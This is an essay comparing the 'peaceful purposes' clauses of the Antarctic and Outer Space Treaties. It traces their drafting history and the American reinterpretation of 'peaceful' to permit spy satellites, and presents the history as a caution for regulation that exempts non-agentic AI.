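# "Peaceful purposes" in the Outer Space and Antarctic Treaties, and what its drift suggests for exempting non-agentic AI

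## The two treaties and the two readings of "peaceful"

The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty are Cold War agreements about places where no state has undisputed sovereignty, and each reserves something for "peaceful purposes". Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. The Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in *Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002), opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October.

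The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty use nearly the same wording about peaceful purposes, but the results differ. No army may build a base or test a weapon in Antarctica. In space, armed forces run fleets of satellites to watch troop movements, intercept communications and guide weapons, and most of the states that operate there regard this as peaceful.

The contrast matters to people who want to restrict agentic AI (AI that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps) but exempt non-agentic AI, such as the proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and give probabilities for answers. Their exemption would depend on one adjective, "non-agentic", and the adjective "peaceful" kept its meaning under the Antarctic Treaty but, on some accounts, lost it under the Outer Space Treaty.

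### What the treaties cover

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The clause | "for peaceful purposes only" (Article I) | "exclusively for peaceful purposes" (Article IV) |
| Where it applies | Everything south of 60° South, ice shelves included | The Moon and other celestial bodies |
| Listed prohibitions | "any measure of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests | On celestial bodies: military bases, installations, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Anywhere in space: stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction |
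| Military personnel | Allowed, with their equipment, for research "or for any other peaceful purpose" | Allowed for research or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment needed for peaceful exploration |
| Inspection | "complete freedom of access at any time" for designated observers (Article VII) | Visits to stations and vehicles on celestial bodies, with "reasonable advance notice" and "on a basis of reciprocity" (Article XII) |

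The Antarctic Treaty comes close to defining "peaceful". Article I prohibits, among other things, all military measures, and it lists bases and manoeuvres only as examples, so the ban also covers military activities that nobody thought of in 1959. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty has a similar list but no general ban on military measures. If an army sent a rover to the Moon to photograph another state's station, the rover would not obviously be a base, a weapons test or a manoeuvre, and whether Article IV bars it may well depend on what "peaceful" means.

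A larger difference is where the clause applies. Celestial bodies are a small part of space. For the void space between them, which includes orbits, Article IV contains only the ban on weapons of mass destruction. Pobjie, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law entry *Outer Space, Military Uses of*, concludes that the treaty does not prohibit placing, testing or using conventional weapons there. On that view the treaty has a scope gap, because the peaceful-purposes clause does not apply in orbit, whatever "peaceful" means.

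Two other provisions do cover orbit. The preamble recognises a common interest in "the exploration and use of outer space for peaceful purposes", with no limit to celestial bodies. Grunert (2021), a US Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, points out in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?* that a preamble helps to interpret a treaty's articles but does not itself impose duties. Article III is binding and requires parties to act in space "in accordance with international law, including the Charter of the United Nations".

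The rights of inspection differ as much as the prohibitions do. In Antarctica, the original signatories and any later party that does substantial research there may send observers. Observers may enter any station, and any ship or aircraft where it loads or unloads. The parties must also give advance notice of military personnel and equipment they intend to bring in. In space, the right to visit applies only where the peaceful-purposes clause does, on the Moon and other celestial bodies. For satellites, Article X gives a state only the right to ask to observe the flight of an object another state has launched, on terms the two states must agree on.

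### Two meanings for one word

The non-military reading of "peaceful" rules out all military activity, aggressive or not. The non-aggressive reading rules out only the unlawful threat or use of force, which the UN Charter already forbids. Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, finds the non-military reading in many early writers on space law and the non-aggressive reading in most recent ones. There is no comparable argument about Antarctica, where Persoz, like most lawyers, takes "peaceful" to mean non-military.

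What the second reading permits depends on two articles of the 1945 United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other manner inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Pobjie explains that "force" here means armed force, whatever the weapon, and excludes economic pressure. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state that invokes this right must report to the Council immediately, and customary law requires its response to be necessary and proportionate. The Council can also authorise force.

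Much military activity falls short of that line, generally including owning weapons. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that possession is not necessarily an unlawful threat, and that it depends on whether the use a state has in mind would itself be unlawful.

One objection to the non-aggressive reading is that Article III already applies the Charter everywhere in space, so if "peaceful" means only compliance with the Charter, the first sentence of Article IV's second paragraph adds nothing. Persoz writes that the reading "empties the principle of its substance". In practice, the loss on the Moon would be smaller than this suggests, because the express bans on bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests bind the parties under either reading.

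The non-military reading also has a difficulty, because it needs a test for what counts as "military". The easiest test would be who operates the equipment, but both treaties rule that out by allowing military personnel to do peaceful work. That leaves purpose, which is hard to establish for anything dual-use, meaning anything that serves both civilian and military ends.

### Four cases in orbit

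Suppose, for the sake of comparison, that a binding duty of peaceful use did extend to orbit.

The non-aggressive reading clearly allows an air force to run a weather satellite. The non-military reading also allows it if the satellite supplies public forecasts, since soldiers may do peaceful work. But if the air force also uses the pictures to choose a day for a bombing raid, a strict interpreter would have to call the satellite military, even though its hardware and orbit are the same. An inspector who examined it before launch could not have told whether it would be used for forecasts alone or for bombing raids too.

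The two readings give opposite answers about a spy satellite. Reconnaissance is a military function, so the non-military reading excludes it even if the satellite never harms anyone. The non-aggressive reading allows it because watching another state is not force. Persoz notes that even a spy satellite's close approach to another state's spacecraft would be unfriendly without being an armed attack. But governments also use satellites to verify compliance with arms control treaties, some of which refer to them as "national technical means" of verification. A complete ban on military observation from orbit would therefore remove one of the main ways of checking compliance with other bans.

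A jammer in orbit is a transmitter that drowns out another satellite's signals. The non-military reading bars a military jammer from the day it is launched. The non-aggressive reading allows a state to station one, because possessing a jammer is not a use of force and a jammer is not a weapon of mass destruction. It is much less clear whether the state may switch it on. Pobjie finds the law unsettled on whether temporary, reversible effects amount to a "use of force". International radio rules prohibit harmful interference but make exceptions for military installations. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty calls for consultation before a state risks harmful interference with others' peaceful activities, but does not ban that interference.

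The jammer example shows a weakness in the non-aggressive reading, because what the reading permits changes whenever states change their view of what counts as force or self-defence. Persoz expects pressure for such changes and notes that the United States has already called "use of force" an unclear term in the context of space.

**An attack on another state's satellite.** An unprovoked attack is not peaceful under either reading, but the readings differ on self-defence. Shooting back is a military act, so the non-military reading, taken literally, would exclude it, though it is hard to imagine a government under attack accepting that. The non-aggressive reading permits a necessary and proportionate response. However, a collision or explosion in orbit throws out debris that endangers everyone's satellites, and Pobjie thinks even threatening such a strike in self-defence might be unlawful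 as disproportionate. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, the test left several thousand trackable fragments. It was plainly military, but a test on a state's own satellite does not by itself breach a rule against force between states.

### How lawyers choose between meanings

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for settling such a dispute. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, other relevant rules of international law, and subsequent practice (what the parties do under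 the treaty afterwards) if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the drafting records and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd result.

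The Convention itself governs neither treaty, because it is later than both and its Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them. Articles 31 and 32 still apply to both treaties because they are also customary international law, which binds states through general practice that they accept as law. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) annexes a set of conclusions by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law. The second conclusion is that Articles 31 and 32 "also apply as customary international law".

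The Antarctic Treaty is easy to interpret, because the sentence after "peaceful purposes only" prohibits military measures. In the Outer Space Treaty, the ordinary meaning of "peaceful" settles little, because the word can mean the opposite of war or of anything military. The context supports both readings. Grunert finds support for the non-aggressive reading in Article III's reference to the UN Charter, but the same article makes that reading redundant, because the Charter already prohibits aggression.

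Pobjie reports that defenders of the non-military reading also draw on other treaties. They argue that the phrase should mean the same on the Moon as in Antarctica, and that the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency also contrasts peaceful uses of atomic energy with military ones. These are separate agreements with their own parties, so they are not "context" in the Convention's sense, but they are still decent evidence of how governments used the phrase at the time.

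The main argument on the other side relies on subsequent practice, for which the Commission's conclusions set a fairly demanding standard. The conduct must apply the treaty and show a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. Silence can count as acceptance, but only "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Clear, specific and repeated practice carries more weight. Conduct that does not establish agreement among the parties can serve only as a supplementary aid under Article 32. Practice may widen or narrow the range of possible meanings, but the Commission found no general recognition that parties can amend a treaty through practice.

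By that standard, military satellites are weaker evidence than they seem. A satellite in orbit is not on a celestial body, so a state that launches one is not applying the clause about celestial bodies. Decades of such launches could be lawful whatever "peaceful" means on the Moon. Official statements that define the phrase are better evidence, provided other parties noticed them and had reason to answer.

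Persoz would go further and give state practice less weight wherever security fears drive it, since a state may adopt a permissive reading to keep up with a rival, not because it thinks the reading is correct. The worry is reasonable, but this rule seems hard to apply because nearly everything states do about weapons has a security motive. An interpreter who discounted all of it would have little practice left to consult on arms control treaties. The narrower point about silence is more persuasive. A government without a space programme may fail to object because it lacks interest, knowledge or staff, so its silence is poor evidence of agreement.

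Because so much is left open, the drafting records matter more than usual under Article 32, and specialists disagree about them too. Pobjie cites the space lawyer Fabio Tronchetti's argument that the records do not support the non-military reading, while Persoz finds that many delegations in the records used "peaceful" and "non-military" as synonyms.

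## 1958–1961: How the Antarctic Treaty was written to exclude military measures

In 1958 seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Only the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, on the Antarctic Peninsula, the warmest and most accessible part of the continent. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, notes that the British claim covered the whole Argentine sector and all but ten degrees of longitude of the Chilean one. An Argentine party had once fired warning shots over the heads of a British expedition.

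Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had claimed territory in Antarctica or recognised anyone else's claims, though each reserved its rights. Both had stations there. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, an intelligence estimate from February 1958, counted five Soviet bases, all in the sector Australia claimed, with a sixth on the way.

These stations took part in the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and brought scientists from twelve countries to Antarctica. Governments informally agreed that nobody would gain politically from the work. Hayton points out that this "gentleman's agreement" ended with the programme, so from January 1959 new activity in Antarctica could again support a territorial claim.

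### Who wanted a continent without forces

The southern claimants would have been the nearest neighbours of any military base in Antarctica. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS by a former head of an American inspection team, argues that they had another reason to want military bases banned. The treaty would stop them from enforcing their claims, and they did not want anyone to threaten them from land they considered theirs but could not administer.

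American officials were divided. At the 6 March meeting of the president's National Security Council (1958), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to claim territory quickly and keep the Soviet Union out of any joint administration. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had once held the same view, but dropped it because he saw no way to remove the Soviets without force and expected an American claim to set off rival ones. He thought demilitarising the whole area would meet legitimate American aims.

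The US Navy also had a large investment at McMurdo, in the sector New Zealand claimed. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, worried that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Paul Daniels, the department's adviser on Antarctica, had just argued that an international regime would avoid the sovereignty question and guarantee access to the whole continent.

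Soviet motives are harder to establish, because much of the evidence is American guesswork. The CIA's analysts thought the Soviet Union wanted scientific data, unrestricted access and equal status with other countries. They had no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible military value of the data. Belgium, Japan and South Africa, the other three countries in the negotiations, had no claims to defend, so a treaty that guaranteed access probably suited them too.

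In May 1958, the United States invited the other eleven governments to negotiate. Diplomats from the twelve countries settled much of the treaty in dozens of informal meetings in Washington before the formal conference opened in October 1959.

### Article I, part by part

The Americans had trouble deciding exactly what to ban. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records a second meeting in January 1958, at which Burke asked for a careful definition of "demilitarization" because an airfield can easily become a military one. General Eddleman suggested a rule against using Antarctica for "purely military purposes", and Daniels thought that was probably better. *The Antarctic Treaty* has no qualifier like "purely", which would have left a large loophole, since a runway that serves scientists in summer and could serve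 bombers in a war is not purely military.

Article I combines a general rule, a ban, a set of examples and a permission. Suppose an air force wants a station in Antarctica to intercept foreign military radio traffic. If the article contained only the general rule, "peaceful purposes only", the air force could read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" and argue that listening harms nobody. The ban on "any measures of a military nature" rules out that argument, because a measure can be military without harming anyone.

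The ban would be incomplete without the general rule. If a claimant sent armed police to drive a rival's scientists off the ice, it could argue that police work is not a military measure, but it would have more trouble calling the operation peaceful. The words "inter alia" (among other things) come before the ban, and CSIS reads them to mean that military measures are only one kind of non-peaceful use.

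The treaty's listed examples, which include bases and weapons tests, make clear that the obvious cases are banned, and the words "such as" extend the ban to military uses that aren't listed. CIA analysts named several uses that the Soviet Union might conceivably want one day: missile tests, bases for submarines and aircraft, a military communications network, and the monitoring of reconnaissance satellites. A closed list would have covered the tests and bases but left the communications and monitoring open to dispute.

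The article's second paragraph permits the use of military personnel and equipment for scientific research "or for any other peaceful purpose". This permission is needed mainly because of the ban, since few would otherwise have doubted that such use was allowed. Several countries relied on their armed forces to support their scientists. Without the permission, they would have had to reduce their research or interpret "military nature" loosely enough to allow a navy's cargo aircraft, and the same interpretation could then have been used to allow other aircraft. The drafters could keep the ban strict because they expressly exempted military personnel and equipment used for peaceful purposes.

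This exemption became broader during the negotiations. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) describes a lunch at which Daniels discussed the American draft with the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov. The draft allowed military personnel only for peaceful scientific purposes, and Daniels proposed dropping the restriction to science, partly so that soldiers could serve as inspectors. Menshikov remarked that this seemed "new" but gave no sign of disagreement. The broader exemption is less risky than it looks, because an activity must still be peaceful to qualify and the first paragraph of Article I already rules out military measures. The other parties can also see who is using the exemption, because Article VII requires advance notice.

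Article I still contains no test for dual-use equipment, so Burke's airfield remains a hard case. The parties can discuss such questions at their regular meetings under Article IX, but any measure they adopt on peaceful use needs the approval of every government entitled to take part.

A looser ban might have failed at the outset. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the CIA estimate, warning that an exception even for mainly defensive weapons would make Moscow suspect a plan to bring in Western forces. The bureau thought the Soviet Union would then probably stay out of the treaty and might develop military elements at its own stations.

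### Nuclear explosions

Article I bans weapons tests, but it does not clearly ban a nuclear explosion for engineering or research. The United States and Britain at first wanted to keep that option. The southern states feared fallout, and Americas Quarterly recounts that Argentina surprised the other delegations four days into the conference by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions.

Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* reports the debate of early November 1959. Australia and Argentina had proposed a compromise that would allow nuclear explosions "of a non-military nature" after notice and consultation. The Soviet Union wanted to delete the exception because it would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. Argentina, Chile and New Zealand also preferred a complete ban, and New Zealand listed three weaker options in case the conference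 rejected the ban.

The Soviet objection was a good one, whatever its motive, because an inspector who found a nuclear device could not tell from the hardware whether its owner meant to dig a harbour or improve a warhead. Article V therefore bans "any nuclear explosions", whatever their stated purpose, along with the disposal of radioactive waste. It does not ban reactors. The Soviet delegation also said it could accept a treaty with no article on the subject, so the ban was not its condition for signing, and the southern states probably deserve more of the credit.

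The drafters left one route for change. If all the governments with a vote at the regular meetings join a later international agreement on nuclear energy, that agreement's rules apply in Antarctica.

### The frozen claims

A ban on forces would have been hard to sustain if stations and patrols still helped a state win territory. Article IV removes that incentive without deciding who owns what. A state that signs the treaty does not renounce its claim or its basis for one, or change its position on whether to recognise other states' claims. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

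As the conference began, France proposed a version of Article IV that omitted the protection for states that recognise no claims, according to Phleger (1959), *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*. The Americans replied that the protection was essential, and it stayed in.

Article IV also makes inspection easier to accept. Australia can tolerate a Soviet station in its sector, or let American observers land there without asking its permission, without weakening its legal claim. Argentina and Chile were still wary of the arrangement, so they asked for a treaty of only ten years. The final text has no expiry date, but after thirty years any government with a vote at the regular meetings may call a conference to review it.

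### Inspection

The inspection article came from the United States. President Eisenhower had predicted at the March 1958 meeting that an agreement would bring "a very tough inspection problem". Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, urged his colleagues not to seek any unenforceable agreement with the Soviets. Burke had already complained that the Soviets did not keep their agreements, and Daniels had answered that the United States could watch them better inside an international arrangement than outside one. The American draft of November 1958 provided for observers. By October 1959 the *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* made "an effective right of inspection" a condition of signing.

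Under Article VII, each government with inspection rights names its own nationals as observers and can send them anywhere in Antarctica. It needs neither the consent of the state it inspects nor the approval of a joint team or international body. It may also observe any area from the air at any time. CSIS attributes the use of national rather than joint inspections to the Korean War, where the Americans had found it difficult to run inspections with other countries. An earlier draft limited the number of observers, but Daniels and a Soviet diplomat agreed in April 1959 that they could probably do without the limit.

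Two other articles prevent states from obstructing inspections. Article VIII places observers under the jurisdiction of their own state alone, so a host or a claimant cannot prosecute them for what they do on duty. Article IX allows governments to use their treaty rights from the day the treaty enters into force, even if the parties have not agreed on detailed procedures, so a state cannot postpone inspections by prolonging talks.

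The Soviet Union put up little resistance. Menshikov told Daniels at their lunch that he foresaw no major difficulty with the observers. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the superpowers disagreed only about who could join the treaty later and how to settle disputes. Yet Press and McGee (2026) point out in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* that on-site inspection of national facilities was a persistent sticking point for Moscow in this period.

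Antarctica was probably different because inspection there would expose so little. The Soviet stations stood on ice that Moscow did not claim, so foreign inspectors would not be entering Soviet territory, and apparently there was nothing military for them to find. In return, Soviet observers could enter American stations. The treaty also gave the Soviet Union an equal seat, as well as a veto, since the regular meetings can adopt measures only unanimously. The brief thaw around Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959 is a weaker explanation. It may have improved the mood at the conference, but Menshikov had made his remark about the observers four months earlier.

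The Soviet Union was much less accommodating about courts. Hayton records that the United States and Britain wanted some compulsory jurisdiction over disputes, but the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused. Under Article XI, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents. Observers can enter a suspicious building and report what they saw, but no court can rule on whether it breaches Article I unless the country that owns it agrees.

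Some Americans hoped to use the inspection system elsewhere. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) finds that the US government at first justified the Antarctic arrangements as an isolated case, but that their wider potential soon appealed to officials. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the arrangements would give practical experience for agreements on nuclear testing and general disarmament, and others later wanted to copy the model in space.

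### What the parties gave up

No country had to dismantle a base or cancel a weapon to comply with the treaty. Dulles told the National Security Council that everyone agreed there was no likelihood of military use in the immediate future, and Burke doubted that bases in Antarctica were practicable. The Joint Chiefs objected to the policy over territory and Soviet participation, but they named no military project that it would stop.

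The treaty accommodated armed forces where they did have something to lose. Article I permitted their work in support of science, and navies kept their freedom at sea. American negotiators wanted to exclude the high seas from the treaty, and Article VI preserves every state's rights there, even south of 60° South. A government could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover naval exercises in open water, which would be a gap in scope like the one for orbit in the Outer Space Treaty. The US Navy later sought protection for classified papers aboard its ships. A State Department document sets out the interpretation the Navy wanted, which would let observers confirm that the items were papers but not read them.

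Still, the parties gave up future options that Dulles thought might be valuable. He compared Antarctica to Alaska, which had seemed of little use when the United States bought it, and suggested that military needs might arise in perhaps 25 years. Dulles took this as a reason to conclude an agreement early, while Quarles wanted to wait until the United States was ready to enforce one. Dulles had the better argument, at least about wording, because a ban as broad as "any measures of a military nature" is easiest to obtain before any armed service has a programme to defend.

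The same meeting later turned to space exploration. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, listed four motives for it, and the second was military.

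## 1957–1963: How "peaceful" came to allow spy satellites

In January 1957, nine months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, American diplomats submitted a disarmament memorandum to the United Nations. They wanted international inspection of space objects, Persoz writes, as a first step towards a future in which space would be "devoted exclusively to peaceful and scientific purposes". In August, Britain, Canada and France joined the United States in suggesting a technical committee to study how such inspections could work.

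On 10 October, six days after Sputnik went up, the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, said his government would start on this without waiting for agreement on other disarmament questions. Grunert calls this an offer of "complete demilitarization", which slightly overstates it. According to the summary in the United Nations' *First Committee, 983rd Meeting* (1958), when Lodge repeated the offer in November 1958, he said only that the United States would begin discussions at once if other governments agreed to study an inspection system.

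President Eisenhower was blunter in January 1958, when he wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that their countries agree to use space only for peaceful purposes. He complained that both were "now using outer space for the testing of missiles designed for military purposes" and said the time to stop was now.

The Soviet Union answered in March with its own proposal to ban the use of "cosmic space" for military purposes, but only if military bases on foreign territory were also removed. The Czechoslovak delegate, Nosek, defended this link in the November debate. He argued that the American plan would ban or inspect intercontinental missiles, which only the Soviet Union then had, and would leave the United States free to strike the socialist countries from more than 400 air and missile bases around them. Peru's delegate, Víctor Belaúnde, thought it arbitrary to tie space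 to bases and ignore every other aspect of security. Nosek was partisan, but he had a point, since the American proposal would have restricted the one strategic weapon in which Moscow was ahead.

In December 1958 the General Assembly settled for resolution 1348, which recognised a "common aim" that space should be used for peaceful purposes only and set up a temporary committee to study the legal problems. The Soviet Union refused to take part because it objected to the committee's membership. It did join the permanent committee that replaced the temporary one a year later, in which socialist states held seven of the 24 seats, according to *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Kolosov, 1997).

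### What "peaceful" meant in 1958

Persoz argues that all the governments active in these talks used "peaceful" to mean non-military, and the evidence is good. Eisenhower gave missile tests as his example of what a peaceful-purposes agreement would end, even though a test that lands in empty ocean attacks nobody and would be allowed if "peaceful" meant only non-aggressive. The UN's agenda also supports Persoz's reading. In November 1958 delegates debated an item titled "Question of the peaceful use of outer space", and the first topic under it was the Soviet proposal to ban military uses. In the same debate Lodge compared cooperation in space with earlier American support for cooperation on the "non-military application of nuclear energy".

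None of these proposals defined "peaceful", and American officials noted in December 1959 that no state, including the United States, had yet offered a definition. The proposals were also for a future agreement, and Eisenhower did not tell Bulganin that missile tests in space were already illegal. Persoz's word "consensus" fairly describes how diplomats talked, but no government had yet accepted a duty to act accordingly.

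### The search for a right to fly over

While Lodge was proposing inspections, the Eisenhower administration was also planning to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. In a 1999 monograph for Air University, Air Force historian Delbert Terrill traces this interest to Pearl Harbor. Eisenhower was determined to prevent another surprise attack on the United States, especially a nuclear one. He therefore wanted other countries to accept that intelligence satellites could pass freely over their territory, and Terrill finds that the administration cared more about this than about being first into space.

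Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but the convention does not define where airspace ends. Scholars pressed for a treaty to set the limit. The Air Force persuaded the government to resist, reasoning that once satellites were flying, the practice of the states that flew them would shape the law.

This worked rather well. Satellites crossed dozens of borders during the International Geophysical Year, and Belaúnde remarked in 1958 that nobody had protested. In 1959 the UN's temporary committee thought this practice might have started a general rule that space was free for all to use. But it added that its instructions covered only peaceful uses, so the emerging right of passage was limited to peaceful uses too.

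That condition gave Washington a strong reason to care how "peaceful" was defined. If only peaceful satellites had a right to pass, and spy satellites were not peaceful, the Soviet Union could claim the right to shoot them down, as it shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Later that year the United States had its first success with Corona, a secret series of satellites that photographed Soviet territory. From then on, if "peaceful" meant what Eisenhower's letter implied, any agreement that reserved space for peaceful purposes would have deprived the United States of its best source of information about Soviet missiles.

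### Eisenhower's space policy

Dropping the word "peaceful" would also have hurt the United States diplomatically. In its *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1958), the government's first full space policy after Sputnik, the National Security Council expected international cooperation to improve American standing as "a leader in advocating" peaceful uses of space (quoted in *The Development of International Space Cooperation*).

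The National Security Council received a draft of the next policy, *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959), in December 1959. The draft said other countries might accept some military uses as peaceful, or at least tolerate them. It proposed a study of the phrase "peaceful uses of outer space", with the aim of defining it in the way that would "best serve the interests" of the United States.

They disagreed about what should come next. The State Department, NASA and three other civilian bodies wanted a study of the controls needed to keep space for peaceful purposes only. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to ensure first that no agreement would leave the United States at a net military disadvantage. They also attached a footnote to the word "peaceful": "This does not necessarily exclude military applications". The footnote is decent evidence that "peaceful" still ordinarily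 meant non-military in 1959, because people rarely write such a footnote unless they expect readers to assume the opposite.

Grunert attributes both the study and the footnote to Eisenhower's policy, but the adopted text seems to contain neither. The excerpts in the National Security Council's *Eisenhower Directive* (1959) follow the final wording of 26 January 1960. In them, the order for a study is missing from its place in the sequence, and the paragraph on controls is the civilians' version, with an added instruction to give "full consideration" to American security. The famous instruction to define "peaceful" to suit the United States is therefore better treated as a proposal by officials than as an order from Eisenhower.

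The adopted policy still pointed in the same direction. It directed the government to use reconnaissance satellites as soon as reasonably practicable, within any limits the president set, and to plan ways of countering hostile reactions to military uses of space. It also raised the idea of a right of transit for orbiting objects "not equipped to inflict injury or damage". That test would have protected satellites carrying cameras but not weapons, and an inspector could have applied it by examining what a satellite carried. American diplomats ended up defending a much looser test.

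In public, Eisenhower still used the older language. In September 1960 he reminded the General Assembly that governments had just declared Antarctica "off limits" to military preparations, and he suggested extending the principle to space. He proposed only a ban on "warlike activities" on celestial bodies, but the British and Canadian prime ministers, in speeches that month, took him to be proposing a ban on military uses.

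President Kennedy likewise told the Assembly in 1961 that the United States would urge extending the UN Charter to space and reserving space for peaceful use. Persoz infers that the two proposals could not have been the same thing. The inference is reasonable, though a speech is more likely than a treaty to repeat an idea. In December the Assembly acted on the first proposal by adopting Resolution 1721, which the United States had drafted. The resolution commended to states the principles that the Charter applies in space and that all states may explore and use space in conformity with international law, but it did not define "peaceful".

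### The Soviet attack on spy satellites

On 6 June 1962 the Soviet Union gave the UN's legal subcommittee on space a draft declaration of principles, reprinted in the UN's *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). The eighth principle called collecting intelligence on foreign territory by satellite "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". A companion draft on rescuing astronauts would have required states to return any spacecraft that came down on their territory, unless it carried equipment for spying.

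The declaration did not include a general ban on military uses. The Soviet Union still held that such a ban belonged in a wider disarmament agreement, and a narrower ban on spying would have hurt the United States without restricting Soviet military projects. In September, the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, proposed a broader text that would confine states' activities in space "solely" to peaceful uses. Since the committee worked by consensus, neither the ban on spying nor the broader text could pass over American objections.

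The Soviet draft alarmed Washington. An interagency committee set out a response in a secret paper, probably written in mid-1962, which the CIA later released as *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*. The committee advised the government never to declare or imply that reconnaissance was not a "peaceful use". It said officials should avoid the word "reconnaissance" where they could and speak of "observation of the earth". If pressed, they should say that photographs from orbit help with maps and weather forecasts, and that a military application does not make an activity non-peaceful. They could mention the Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov, who had observed the Earth from his spacecraft.

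The committee also listed terms the United States could not accept, though it could accept some of them under specific disarmament agreements. These included declarations of each satellite's purpose, inspection before launch, and any definition of peaceful uses that did not allow "unlimited observation". Five years earlier the United States had itself asked for inspections. Its disarmament plan of April 1962 still provided for inspecting launches to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, but the United States no longer wanted inspectors to decide whether a satellite was peaceful.

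Privately, the committee doubted that the United States could win wide support at the UN for an explicit right to spy from space, and it advised against forcing a vote without a sure majority. It suggested telling allies and selected neutrals about the programme one at a time, orally, and leaving no documents behind. It was cautious partly because the Soviet Union might have some ability to attack satellites by 1963. The committee could not prevent an attack, but it hoped that a general belief in the freedom of space would make one politically damaging for the Soviet Union.

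### Three days in December 1962

The argument became public in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with political and security questions. On 3 December Albert Gore, a Tennessee senator in the American delegation, gave what Persoz identifies as the first explicit American definition of "peaceful". Gore said space should be used only for peaceful purposes, by which he meant "non-aggressive and beneficial" ones. He argued that military activity in space could not be separated from military activity on Earth, and that only general disarmament would end both. Until then, the test for any activity in space was whether it complied with the UN Charter and other international law, not whether it was military, since there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space".

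Gore had in effect adopted the Soviet position of 1958. Lodge had offered to deal with space separately, while Moscow had insisted on making it part of a larger bargain. Now the United States also said that a ban on military uses must wait for general disarmament, and in the meantime its satellites could keep flying.

Hungary's delegate, Csatorday, replied the next day, as summarised in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962). He complained that the United States had reportedly launched up to twenty reconnaissance satellites, had tried to keep them secret despite promising full information about its launches, and was now defending them as lawful. He said that if the Americans believed they had a right to spy on others, they must accept that others had the same right.

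Csatorday then turned to delegations that thought the Charter was a sufficient guide for space. He agreed that the Charter applied there but said it "was not in itself enough", because it did not adequately prevent military use. He cited the Antarctic Treaty. Its signatories certainly knew that the Charter already applied in Antarctica, yet they had expressly reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. Hungary concluded that space needed its own convention, based on the Soviet draft.

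Britain's delegate, Patrick Dean, responded more to the Soviet draft than to the Antarctic point, saying that some of the draft's new "principles" were too close to political controversy to belong in a declaration of law. On 5 December, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1292nd Meeting* (1962), Romania's delegate complained that resolution 1721 did not distinguish between lawful and unlawful activities, and called for a declaration condemning espionage by satellite. Japan, an American ally and a party to the Antarctic Treaty, saw that treaty as grounds for hope that governments could also keep weapons out of space, with proper verification.

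### Was there a workable line?

Gore was right that many satellites serve both soldiers and civilians. The drafters of the 1959 policy had found military uses for weather, communications, navigation and mapping satellites. For instance, measurements that improve a map also help to aim a missile.

Reconnaissance satellites were much easier to classify as military. The American policy of January 1960 referred to "the military use of space, as in the case of reconnaissance satellites", so officials could evidently draw the line when writing for one another. The same paragraph suggested that some of the pictures might also have civilian uses, but the United States had not built Corona for those uses. The United States had also accepted a ban on military measures in Antarctica despite hard cases such as airfields.

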